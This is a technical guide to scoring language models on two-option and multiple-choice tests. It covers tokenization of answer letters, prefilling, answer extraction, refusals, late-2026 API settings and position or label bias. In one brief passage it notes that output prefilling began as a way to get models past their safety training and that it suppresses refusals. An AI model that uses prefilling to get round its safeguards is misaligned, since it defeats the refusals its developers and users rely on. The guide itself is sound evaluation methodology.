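Most tokenizers have two tokens for each letter, one for the letter alone and one for the letter with a space in front. In Llama 3.1's tokenizer, for example, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. They look the same on screen, but the model gives each its own probability.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
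| "A" | 0.30 |
| "A" with a leading space | 0.12 |
| "B" | 0.25 |
| "B" with a leading space | 0.20 |
| everything else | 0.13 |

A tester who looks up only the bare letters finds a probability of 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B, and records A. Looking up only the letters with a space gives 0.12 for A and 0.20 for B, so the tester would record B. Adding both forms gives 0.42 for A and 0.45 for B, so the choice is B. The sum is the best of the three methods, because a reader would take both forms as the same answer. The label mass is 0.87 when both forms are counted, but only 0.55 when the tester counts just the bare letters. Greedy decoding would produce the bare "A", because it is the most probable single token.

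The tester has to add the probabilities of the accepted forms, not their log probabilities, because adding log probabilities multiplies the probabilities. The accepted forms should be the same for both labels, so accepting " A" and "(A" means also accepting " B" and "(B". Lower-case "a" is a bad addition because it is usually the English article.

*Mind the Gap* measured how much the space matters in practice by comparing two ways of ending the prompt. In one, the prompt included the space after "Answer:" as a separate token, and the tester read the bare letter. In the other, the prompt stopped at the colon, and the tester read the letter and the space before it as a single token. Published studies and widely used testing software were split between the two.

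All 15 models did better on MMLU when the space was joined to the answer letter in a single token. The median gain was 0.7 percentage points, and the largest was 2.5, for Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 61.5% to 63.9%. The gains were statistically significant for 13 of the models. There were bigger effects across five other tests, including an 11-point gain for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag.

The space also changed which model came first on MMLU. With the space in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9%. With the space joined to the letter, Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6%. Both leads are under one point, so I wouldn't be surprised if many other small decisions could reverse them too.

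Calibration, measured by the average gap between confidence and accuracy, also improved for 12 of the 15 models. The gap fell from 7.4 points to 1.7 for Gemma 3 4B and from 2.6 to 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. It grew for the other three models, by about one point for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and by less for the other two. Testers who use the probabilities as well as the choices therefore have another reason to get the space right.

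The accuracy advantage remained with five worked examples in the prompt and with labels in parentheses. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in text before giving its letter, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer significant. The effect likely arises because "Answer: D" in ordinary text is tokenized with the space attached to the letter, so a prompt that ends in a separate space is unusual for the model.

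Number labels gave identical results under both methods because the Llama 3.1 tokenizer always splits the space from the digit. If the prompt stops at the colon, the next token is the space, and the label comes after it. With number labels, the prompt therefore has to end with the space.

*Mind the Gap* recommends reading the letter with its space, which is sensible for a base model and a prompt that ends in "Answer:". A chat model's reply starts after a marker instead of a colon, so the bare letter may well be more natural. Adding the probabilities of both forms works in either case. The tester should still print the ten most probable tokens for a few spare questions, since this takes a minute and would expose most errors of this kind.

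### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Even with the right tokens, the likelier label may not be the answer that the model would have written. The clearest evidence is from chat models released in 2023. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, read the choices of six models in two ways, from the log probabilities of the option letters and from the full written reply. These are the results on MMLU, with a prompt that asked for a single letter:

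| Model | Share of questions where the two differed | Accuracy from written reply | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The first-token reading lowered every model's measured accuracy, by up to 7 points. The two readings also disagreed far more often than one would expect from the difference in accuracy. For Mistral 7B v0.1, about one answer in seven was different, but accuracy differed by less than a point because most of the differences cancelled out. A tester who compares only accuracy could miss this, and it would matter for anything that uses individual answers, such as a check of whether the model chooses the same option in both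 orders.

Some of the disagreement came from openings such as "Sure", and some from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the MMLU subject on moral scenarios, so it scored zero on its written replies, but the first-token method still assigned it answers.

Wang and colleagues also found that an example in the prompt can affect the first token much more than it affects the written answer. In one test on survey questions, the prompt showed the expected format with an example ending in "Answer: C". The first-token reading for Llama 2 70B then gave C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

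These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Mixtral and the largest Llama 2 already did much better than the smallest model. A year later, Molfese and colleagues also found high agreement when the prompt specified the answer format. I would still compare the first token with the written reply on about 50 prompts for any new model, because the size of the mismatch varied so much between models.

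When the two readings differ, the right one to use depends on the purpose of the test. The written reply is what a user would see. Comparing the labels shows which option the model favours when it can reply only with a label. This can be informative for a base model or a model that refuses often, but a tester shouldn't present it as the model's usual behaviour.

### Starting the reply for the model

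A simple way to get a letter as the first token is to write the opening of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. The tester puts a phrase such as "The correct option is:" right after the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues as if it had written the phrase itself. People first used prefilling to get models past their safety training.

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tried output prefilling on eight instruction-trained models and 14 tests as a way to fix two failures. The first, which they call "misalignment" (unrelated here to a model's goals), is when the most probable first token isn't a label, as in "I believe the answer is A". The second, "misinterpretation", is when the first token is a label but isn't meant as one, as in "A possible answer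 could be C".

Misinterpretation can bias a two-option test towards A. "A" is an English word and "B" isn't, so a reply that opens with the article counts as a choice of A, and a model could seem to prefer A when it was only starting a sentence. The label mass won't reveal this, because the article counts towards it. One check is to let the model write another ten tokens whenever its reply starts with "A", and see whether a sentence follows. The labels "1" and "2" avoid the problem.

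Prefilling raised average accuracy for all eight models, by between 1.8 points for Ministral 8B and 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Cappelletti and colleagues also tested a direct instruction in the prompt as an alternative. The table has results for four of the models on MMLU and on the two-option test StoryCloze:

| Model | Test | Plain prompt | With instruction | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | MMLU | 45.9% | 48.1% | 52.4% |
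| Gemma 7B | StoryCloze | 69.6% | 77.2% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | StoryCloze | 97.6% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | StoryCloze | 93.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | MMLU | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | StoryCloze | 97.3% | 89.9% | 96.9% |

An instruction alone raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on MMLU from 34% to 70%, a large part of the gain it got from prefilling. For Mistral Nemo, however, the instruction lowered accuracy on both tests, while prefilling barely changed it. On StoryCloze, only Gemma 7B gained more than about 3 points from prefilling, and prefilling lowered the same model's accuracy by 13 points on Moral Stories, a test of moral choices.

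A higher score alone doesn't show that the plain reading was wrong, because the added phrase also changes the prompt and might help the model in some other way. But when Cappelletti and colleagues had the models write free replies and used a GPT model to extract the answers, the choices were similar to those from prefilling. This suggests that prefilling mostly recovers answers the models would have given anyway.

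The tester should fix the phrase in advance, like the rest of the prompt, and check whether it ends in a space. The default phrase in these experiments, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ", does end in a space, the arrangement that did worse in *Mind the Gap*. Prefilling also makes refusals much rarer, which is why it works as an attack. A prefilled test therefore can't measure how often the model would otherwise decline to answer.

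### Extracting the choice from a longer reply

If the model writes more than one token, a person or a program has to find the answer in the text. Usually a short program searches for a pattern, such as the first capital A or B. That search would wrongly score both "A possible answer could be B" and "A is wrong, so B" as A.

Errors of this kind can be larger than the effects a tester is trying to measure. Wang and colleagues labelled about 2,000 replies to survey questions by hand and tried several automatic methods on them. String matching got 55% right. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model got 35% without examples and 72% with four. The same model got 96% after training on 80 of the hand-labelled replies and 99% after training on about 1,000.

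Those replies were long and often evasive, so string matching should do much better on replies to a prompt that asks for one letter. Even so, the tester should read a sample of the replies and compare them with the program's output. The sample should include every type of reply that the program couldn't read, and some that start with "A". If the program is wrong on 3% of the sample, a difference of 2 points between two models may be due to extraction errors alone.

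A stricter rule for reading replies is often better than a cleverer one. For example, the program could accept a reply only if it consists of one label, with or without spaces, brackets, asterisks or a full stop, and mark everything else as unreadable. Some good answers will then be marked unreadable, but the tester can count these replies, whereas an answer that the program misreads looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

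### Refusals and unreadable replies

Refusals and unreadable replies are a problem only when the tester reads the answer from generated text. When a reply has no readable choice, the model may have refused, hedged between the options, used the wrong format or run out of its token limit. The tester should count these cases separately because they call for different responses. A refusal is the model's own behaviour, but a reply that hit the limit is a fault in the set-up, and the tester should raise the limit and rerun the whole test.

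How we handle replies with no readable choice can determine which of two models scores higher. The model in the running example gave a readable choice on all 400 prompts and got 300 right, or 75%. Suppose a second model gets 280 right and 80 wrong, and gives no readable choice on the other 40.

| Treatment of the 40 replies | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| count as wrong | 280/400 | 70.0% |
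| count as a guess | (280 + 20)/400 | 75.0% |
| drop | 280/360 | 77.8% |

The second model is behind, level with or ahead of the first depending on how unanswered questions are scored, a rule that many reports leave out. If it had answered every question, it would have scored between 70% and 80%.

Counting unreadable replies as wrong is the best default for the main score, because a user who asked for A or B and got neither didn't get a correct answer. It also prevents a model from improving its score by avoiding hard questions. Dropping the replies rewards such avoidance, since it removes questions after the model has seen them. The tester should publish the number of unreadable replies and the accuracy among readable ones next to the main score. For a claim about what the model knows, reporting the full range is more honest than reporting any one of the three numbers.

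Counting responses without a letter as wrong also changes the chance level. A program that guesses at random but fails to give a letter on 10% of prompts scores 45%, not 50%. The know-or-guess formula from the opening section no longer applies, because it assumes every question gets an answer.

In a test with swapped pairs, the tester should count a pair with one unreadable reply as incomplete rather than inconsistent, because the model didn't choose two different options. The tester can also check whether unreadable replies are more common when the correct option is A or when it is B, since an uneven split would look like a preference for one label.

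Some testers resend a prompt until the model returns a label. This gives extra attempts to the prompts on which the model was least likely to return one. If retries are necessary, the written plan should set the same limit for every prompt.

### What companies allow in late 2026

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the tester can read every logit and use any of these methods. Commercial models allow much less access, and testers often can't get the strongest ones to answer without generating reasoning tokens first.

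Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls hidden reasoning "thinking". According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking is always on for Claude Fable 5.2. Requests that try to disable it or prefill the reply return an error, and customers have to leave out the temperature setting.

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that a model whose thinking is "always on" still decides for each request whether to think, and may answer a simple question directly. The count of thinking tokens returned with each reply shows whether it did. A tester could run Fable 5.2 at its lowest effort setting and look for replies with a count of zero, but the model skips thinking on questions it judges simple, so the score on those replies wouldn't represent the whole test. Asking the model in the prompt not to deliberate isn't reliable either, since in Anthropic's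 tests this didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

Thinking tokens count towards the token limit, so a limit chosen for a one-letter reply can run out before the model has written any text. The fallback option sends a declined request to a different model. If a tester switches it on, some of the answers credited to Fable 5.2 will come from Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5.

Other Claude models do allow immediate answers, and Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists the settings for each one. Sonnet 5 accepts requests with thinking disabled, and Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 accept them only at effort "high" or below. Sonnet 5.5 rejects "disabled", but its "between_tools" setting turns off thinking before the reply. Opus 5.5 has no setting that turns thinking off.

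Anthropic warns that Opus 5 can occasionally put internal tags into its visible text when thinking is disabled. A tag at the start would hide the answer from a program that reads only the first token. Instructions not to think or reason make these tags more common, so the tester should turn thinking off in the settings and have the prompt ask only for A or B. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* now lists the model as legacy, so the model may not be the best choice for a long-running series of tests.

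With the older Claude Fable 5, a tester can avoid the always-on thinking by forcing the model to call a tool. Tools are functions that developers give a model, which it calls by filling in fields. The tester could define a tool with one field that accepts only A or B. According to Anthropic's documentation, a forced call starts the response, with no thinking before it. Fable 5 accepts forced calls, but Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject them. The tool's definition also becomes part of the prompt, so the result isn't strictly comparable with that of a plain A or B question.

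None of this provides log probabilities, so a tester should work from the text of the reply. Opus 5 also accepts only the default temperature, so a single reply from it is a sample and may not be the more likely label.

OpenAI controls hidden reasoning with a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "none" as an option for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Unless the effort is "none", customers can't request log probabilities or set the temperature, so GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities. The wording implies that log probabilities are available for the three models that accept "none", and one trial request will show whether they are.

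According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model supports structured outputs, which hold the reply to a fixed format. This prevents unreadable replies but doesn't constrain the reasoning before the visible answer. The model doesn't support OpenAI's older completions service, so a tester can't have it continue a bare piece of text ending in "Answer:".

The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, appear to continue the pattern. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that Astra also rejects an effort of "none". A tester should try the setting before using either model.

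As of early December 2026, the options for an immediate answer look like this:

| Model | Immediate answer on every prompt? | What the tester can read |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight base models | yes | all probabilities, text |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | yes, with effort "none" | text, probably log probabilities |
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 5.5 | yes, with thinking disabled | text |
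| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes, with "between_tools" | text |
| Claude Fable 5 | probably, through a forced tool call | the tool's A or B field |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | no | text, sometimes after thinking |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | text |

OpenAI also sells the Decisions API, which is built with GPT-6 Luna and seems suited to two-option questions because it handles questions with a limited set of answers. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced its general release in October. Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked it whether a photo of pelicans contained any mammals and got back a probability of 0.0. A tester shouldn't assume that this number equals the probability of the token "Yes" in GPT-6 Luna. A score from the service is also little evidence of how Luna answers in a conversation. Typed decision models like this one can have a position bias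 too, so each question still needs to be asked with the options in both orders.

When only some models in a comparison provide log probabilities, it is fairest to use a method that works for all of them. If one model returns only text, the tester can read the first label in every model's text and report the other models' log probabilities separately. If the tester instead compared label probabilities for an open-weight model and read text from a Claude model, the open-weight model would have a choice recorded on every prompt, while the Claude model could lose points for refusals and formatting.

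## Measuring a preference for one position or label

On the same 200 questions, the model in the invented test is right 90% of the time when the correct option is A and 60% when it is B. So something other than the content of the options must affect its choices. It could be a position preference (a tendency to choose the option printed first or last) or a label preference (a tendency to choose a certain label, such as A, whichever option it marks).

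### Why swapping the options can't separate the two

When the tester swaps Omar and Priya, A is still the first option in both prompts. A preference for the letter A therefore produces the same answers as a preference for the first option.

Published tests also confound position with label. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four positions of a test for teachers and found that some models avoid D. They note that their method "cannot separate token-level and positional bias", where "token-level" means a preference for the label. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered 84% of 50 questions correctly. That score looked unremarkable, but the system had chosen D 22 times, C 12 times, and A and B 8 times each. D was always the last option, so the counts don't show whether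 the system preferred the label or the position.

To separate them, the tester has to vary the order of the labels as well as the order of the options. This gives four prompts per question:

| Order of the labels | Correct option printed first | Correct option printed second |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A. Priya / B. Omar | A. Omar / B. Priya |
| B, then A | B. Priya / A. Omar | B. Omar / A. Priya |

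Suppose the tester runs the invented test again with B printed above A, which takes another 400 prompts. Each name then appears once in every combination of label and position. With A on top, the model chose A in 65% of prompts. If it still chooses A in 65% of prompts with A at the bottom, it prefers the label A. If it chooses A in only 35%, it prefers the first position. A result of 50% would mean that the two preferences are about equally strong, so they add up when A is on top and cancel out when A is at the bottom.

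The drawback of putting "B" above "A" is that the unusual order can lower accuracy. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) shuffled the labels of four-option questions this way in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 63.9%.

Many testers don't need the extra prompts. Swapping the options is enough to show how much the score depends on the arrangement. The full design is worth its cost when the tester wants to know what to change, since new labels can't fix a preference for the first position. (In a yes/no question, the labels also have meanings of their own, which makes the separation harder.)

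### Evidence and preference in log odds

Log probabilities show how strong a preference is on each question. The log odds for the first option are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the second option's, which equals the first option's log probability minus the second's. Zero is a tie, and a positive number means the model favours the first option.

Let s be the evidence for the correct answer, meaning everything about the content of the question and options that pulls the model towards the right one. Let b be its preference for the first option. The log odds for the first option are then

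+s + b when the first option is correct

−s + b when the second option is correct

Swapping the options reverses the sign of s but does not change b. Therefore, b is half the sum of the two log odds, and s is half the difference.

In the original prompt about Lena, Omar and Priya, the first option was Omar, with a probability of 0.31, and the second was Priya, with 0.62. The log odds for the first option were ln(0.31/0.62), or −0.69. Suppose that with Priya first, the model gives A a probability of 0.80 and B 0.10. The log odds are then ln 8, or 2.08, so b is (2.08 − 0.69)/2, or about 0.69, and s is (2.08 + 0.69)/2, or about 1.39. A b of 0.69 doubles the odds of the first option. The evidence for Priya, s, is twice as large as b, so the model gets the question right in both orders.

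Now suppose b is positive and the program takes the likelier option. When the correct option comes first, the model is right if s + b is above zero, so s has to be greater than −b. When the correct option comes second, the model is right if −s + b is below zero, so s has to be greater than b. That leaves three cases:

- If s is greater than b, the model is right in both orders.
- If s is between −b and b, the model chooses the first option in both orders, so it is right only when the correct option comes first.
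- If s is less than −b, the model is wrong in both orders.

If b is negative, the same reasoning applies with the second option as the favourite. Apart from exact ties, position therefore decides the answer exactly when the size of s is smaller than the size of b. Here is what a b of 0.69 does to questions with different amounts of evidence:

| Evidence s | Probability of correct option when first | Probability of correct option when second | Result |
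|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 | right in both orders |
| 1.39 | 0.89 | 0.67 | right in both orders |
| 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.40 | right only when first |
| −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 | right only when first |
| −3.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 | wrong in both orders |

The preference is the same in every row, but it changes the choice only where the model is unsure. A model can have a strong preference and still do well on an easy test, because few questions are close enough for the preference to change the answer. The same model could score much worse on a harder test.

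There is good evidence that real models behave this way. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, ran 41 open models on up to 12 tests, including the two-option tests PIQA and WinoGrande. They compared questions where a model's answer changed with the order of the options to questions where it didn't. For a typical model and test, if you pick one question of each kind at random, the one whose answer changed has the smaller gap between its top two options about 85% of the time.

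One of their examples asks what type of energy a radiator gives off. The small model Phi-3 Mini chose A in all four arrangements, regardless of which answer was labeled A. In the three arrangements where the correct answer, "heat", was not A, the model still came close to choosing it, giving it 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability.

Ok and colleagues also found that more accurate models change their answers much less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is partly arithmetic, because on a two-option test every question with a changing answer produces one wrong answer. A model with 95% accuracy can therefore change its answer on at most 10% of questions. The correlation also held where this limit made no difference.

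The same log odds can be used to separate the preference for the first position, p, from the preference for the letter A, l. With A printed first, b is p + l, and with B printed first, b is p − l. Suppose the two prompts about Priya with B on top give log odds of 1.10 and −1.68. Their mean is −0.29, which is b for that layout. Since b is 0.69 with A on top, p is (0.69 − 0.29)/2, or 0.20, and l is (0.69 + 0.29)/2, or 0.49, so the preference for the letter is larger than the preference for the position.

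For a single question, s and b just rewrite two measurements, so they always fit. A tester who uses one value of b for a whole test assumes that b is the same for every question. In the invented test, the model gets ten questions right only when the correct option comes second, and a single positive b could never produce even one such question.

### The invented test in one table

A tester who has only the answers, without probabilities, can sort the questions by what happened in the two orders:

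| | Right when B is correct | Wrong when B is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when A is correct | 110 | 70 | 180 |
| Wrong when A is correct | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The model answered correctly in 180 of the 200 prompts where A was correct (90%) and in 120 of the 200 where B was correct (60%). It chose A in those 180 prompts and in the 80 where it got B wrong, which is 260 of 400 prompts, or 65%. Since A was correct in exactly half of the prompts, we would expect a model with no preference to choose it about 50% of the time.

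The 110 and 10 consistent answers on the diagonal can't contribute to this excess, because a model that sticks with one option chooses A once and B once. The excess comes entirely from the other 80 questions, which are 40% of the test. The model chose A both times on 70 of them and B both times on 10, so 87.5% of its answers to these questions were A.

Ok and colleagues show that when every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of a model's choices equals the share of questions whose answers change multiplied by how far those answers lean. In the invented test, answers change on 40% of questions, and those answers lean 37.5 points above one half. The product is 15 points, which is the distance from 50% to 65%.

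So the 65% alone can't describe the model. Another model could change its answer on only 30% of the questions, always choose A on those, and also reach 65%. In the data of Ok and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B on PIQA and Llama 3.2 3B on a logic test had nearly the same unevenness from opposite combinations of the two numbers. Reporting all four counts is better and takes only one line.

### What the answer key does to the score

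Most testers ask each question once, in whatever order the test's author chose. The share of questions with A as the correct option then affects the score. If that share is a, the invented model's expected accuracy is

0.90a + 0.60(1 − a) = 0.60 + 0.30a

Suppose the tester asks the 200 questions once each, and the answer key has A for 160 of them, or 80%. The model gets 90% of those 160 right, which is 144, and 60% of the other 40, which is 24. Its reported accuracy is 168/200, or 84%. If the key has A for only 40 questions, the model gets 36 + 96 = 132 right, or 66%. (This assumes that the questions with A as the answer are no easier or harder than the rest.)

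| Share of A in the answer key | Expected accuracy | Accuracy of a program that always answers A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 20% | 66% | 20% |

The model is the same in all three rows. The 84% is also much less impressive next to a program that scores 80% without reading the input.

An uneven answer key can make two equally good models score differently. For example, one model might be right on 90% of questions when A is correct and 60% when B is correct, while a second model with the opposite preference is right on 60% and 90%. Both score 75% if the key is split evenly between A and B, but if A is correct on 80% of questions, the first scores 84% and the second 66%.

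In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed how large this effect could be by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same position. LLaMA 30B's score rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and fell to 41.2% when every correct answer was D. GPT-3.5 Turbo normally scored 14 points higher than LLaMA 30B, but with every correct answer at A it scored 65.3%, about 3 points lower.

A balanced key brings the expected score back to 75%, but it doesn't remove the preference. The order of the options still determines the model's answer on 80 of the 200 questions. This matters to anyone who uses the individual answers, for example to find out which topics a model is bad at.

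A tester who has only one order per question can compare accuracy on questions where A is correct with accuracy on questions where B is correct. A gap could come from a preference or from one group being harder. Testing each question in both orders avoids this problem because both groups then contain the same questions.

### Two options and rising uncertainty

*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) is the most direct test of the link between uncertainty and preference on two-option questions. They used 7,609 Italian questions about short passages and had Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer for each. The model being tested saw the passage in the easiest version but not in the next. In the hardest version, it got no passage and two irrelevant answers, so neither was correct.

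Two additional sets are based on human judgements. WebGPT has 14,346 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, and the better one is whichever people rated higher. Winning Arguments has 807 pairs of Reddit replies, and in each pair one reply changed the original poster's mind. Five models received every pair in both orders.

Labruna and colleagues use two measures, position consistency and preference fairness. Position consistency is the share of swapped pairs with consistent answers. Preference fairness is the strength of the lean towards one position, from 0 for none to 1 for a model that always picks the same position, so a higher number means the model is less fair. The invented test has a position consistency of 120/200, or 0.60, and a preference fairness of 0.30. A model that guesses at random would have a position consistency of about 0.50 and a preference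 fairness of about 0, so using both measures helps distinguish guessing from a preference for one position.

When every reply is readable, preference fairness is just the gap between the accuracies in the two orders. The table gives those accuracies in percent, with the correct or better answer first and then second:

| Material | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 2 | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
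| With passage | 94.0 / 84.6 | 91.8 / 90.7 | 93.0 / 90.9 | 93.0 / 91.3 | 92.3 / 91.2 |
| Without passage | 66.2 / 28.8 | 69.5 / 66.2 | 76.5 / 61.2 | 69.3 / 76.2 | 63.7 / 76.1 |
| Two irrelevant answers | 64.8 / 10.8 | 41.1 / 59.0 | 61.6 / 26.2 | 25.6 / 52.2 | 70.5 / 28.8 |
| WebGPT | 83.7 / 37.2 | 73.6 / 56.3 | 79.1 / 49.0 | 64.9 / 69.6 | 78.8 / 50.5 |
| Winning Arguments | 41.1 / 75.8 | 30.2 / 82.3 | 32.1 / 80.8 | 47.0 / 76.6 | 17.8 / 82.0 |

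The average absolute gap is about 3 points with the passage, 15 without it and 35 with two irrelevant answers. The log odds predict this pattern when s shrinks and b stays the same size.

But b doesn't stay the same. Phi-4 favours the second answer when the passage is missing, the first when both answers are irrelevant, and the second again, by 64 points, on Winning Arguments. All five models favour the second reply on Winning Arguments, while four of them favour the first answer on WebGPT. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that the stronger argument often comes later, as a rebuttal, but they didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a preference measured on one kind of question may not carry over to another, even for the same model.

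There are several reasons to be careful with the exact numbers. Without the passage, Llama gave 507 unusable replies in one order and 2,026 in the other. If those counted as wrong, they could explain up to 20 points of its 37-point gap. Gemma gave no unusable replies on the same questions, and its gap was only 3 points. Also, only the versions without a passage instructed the model to pick the more plausible answer if neither seemed right. When both answers are irrelevant, "accuracy" only means agreement with an arbitrary choice of which one to call correct.

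Labruna and colleagues say the bias grows exponentially. That seems too strong, because the three levels of uncertainty are only ranked, and fitting a curve requires knowing how far apart they are. The prompts for the Italian questions always print "A)" before "B)", so the growing bias could be toward a label, a position or both.

### Whether labels or positions cause it

Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the causes by testing 20 models from 2023. They measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the letters that can hold the correct answer. For the invented test's 90% and 60%, that would be 15 points. They then compared the normal layout with two others. In one, they shuffled the labels, so that B might come first and A third. In the other, they removed the labels and had the model choose an option by its text.

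These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in percentage points:

| Layout | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Normal labels | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Shuffled labels | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Shuffling barely changed the differences between letters. It breaks the link between letter and position, so those differences should have mostly disappeared if position were the main cause. Removing the labels eliminated most of the bias, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that label preference is the main cause. When they cut the questions down to two options, removing the labels clearly reduced the bias for most models, but not for Llama 2 13B or the two smallest Falcon models.

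The result without labels is weaker evidence than the result from the shuffled layout. When Zheng and colleagues removed the labels for the open models, they instead compared the probabilities of the option texts, divided by length, so the form of the question changed too.

Removing the labels didn't eliminate position preference in every model either. LLaMA 30B's bias on MMLU only fell from 8.5 to 7.0 points, and Llama 2 13B's rose from 7.5 to 9.6. Zheng and colleagues suggest that label and position preferences can partly cancel out. In the notation above, this means p and l have opposite signs, so removing l makes b larger.

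*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no labels. The labels seem to have reduced a preference for the first position. Writing a question is a different task from answering one, so this is only indirect evidence about how models answer.

Labruna and colleagues' results are compatible with the finding that position matters less than labels, though the researchers present them as a challenge to it. Their design couldn't distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first answer, and either would matter more as questions get harder. The 2023 result comes from old models, so a tester who needs to know the cause of a current model's preference should run the two-by-two design on that model.

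Another way to measure a preference is to ask questions that have no answer, since s should then be close to zero and the log odds are mostly b. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built 1,000 four-option questions out of random words, with a correct answer picked at random, so a model should get about 25%. With lettered options and five solved examples, no model averaged below 40%, and some got more than 95%.

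Much of that came from the examples. Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answers to one position in the examples too, so a model could succeed by copying the pattern in the examples. A tester who uses nonsense questions to measure b should therefore leave examples out or balance them. The tester should also treat the result as a rough check, because the preference changed so much between sets in the study by Labruna and colleagues.

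Nowak and colleagues also replaced the letters with identical dashes and had the model write out its chosen option. Using the same label for every option prevents a label preference, and several models fell to near chance on the nonsense questions. However, the answer is no longer a single token with this method.

### How the preference varies with model size and reasoning

The best recent measurements come from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They ran each model four times on the roughly 14,000 MMLU questions, with every correct answer at A, then B, C and D. The table gives the spread, the highest of the four accuracies minus the lowest, in percentage points. None of the models used a built-in thinking mode, so "reasoning" here means written reasoning that the prompt asked for.

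| Model | Immediate answer, no examples | Immediate answer, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
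| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Position bias declines very unevenly with model size, so measuring a model's bias is more reliable than inferring it from size. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, which is true if you compare the smallest model, at 15.3 points, with GPT-5.2, at 3.6. But the spread for immediate answers is 7.8 points for the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 12.1 for the one with 235 billion. DeepSeek-V4 is more than twice as large as V3.2, and its spread is five times as wide.

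Written reasoning usually narrows the spread. Without examples, it did so for six of the eight models, and Qwen3-235B's spread fell from 12.1 points to 2.7. This fits the idea that preference matters most when evidence is weak, since reasoning should give the model more evidence before it answers. The other two models were DeepSeek-V3.2, whose spread rose from 1.6 points to 3.4, and GPT-5.2, whose spread stayed at 3.6. With five examples, reasoning widened GPT-5.2's spread from 2.2 points to 8.1. A model with a low spread when it reasons can also have a high one when it answers immediately, as DeepSeek-V4 does.

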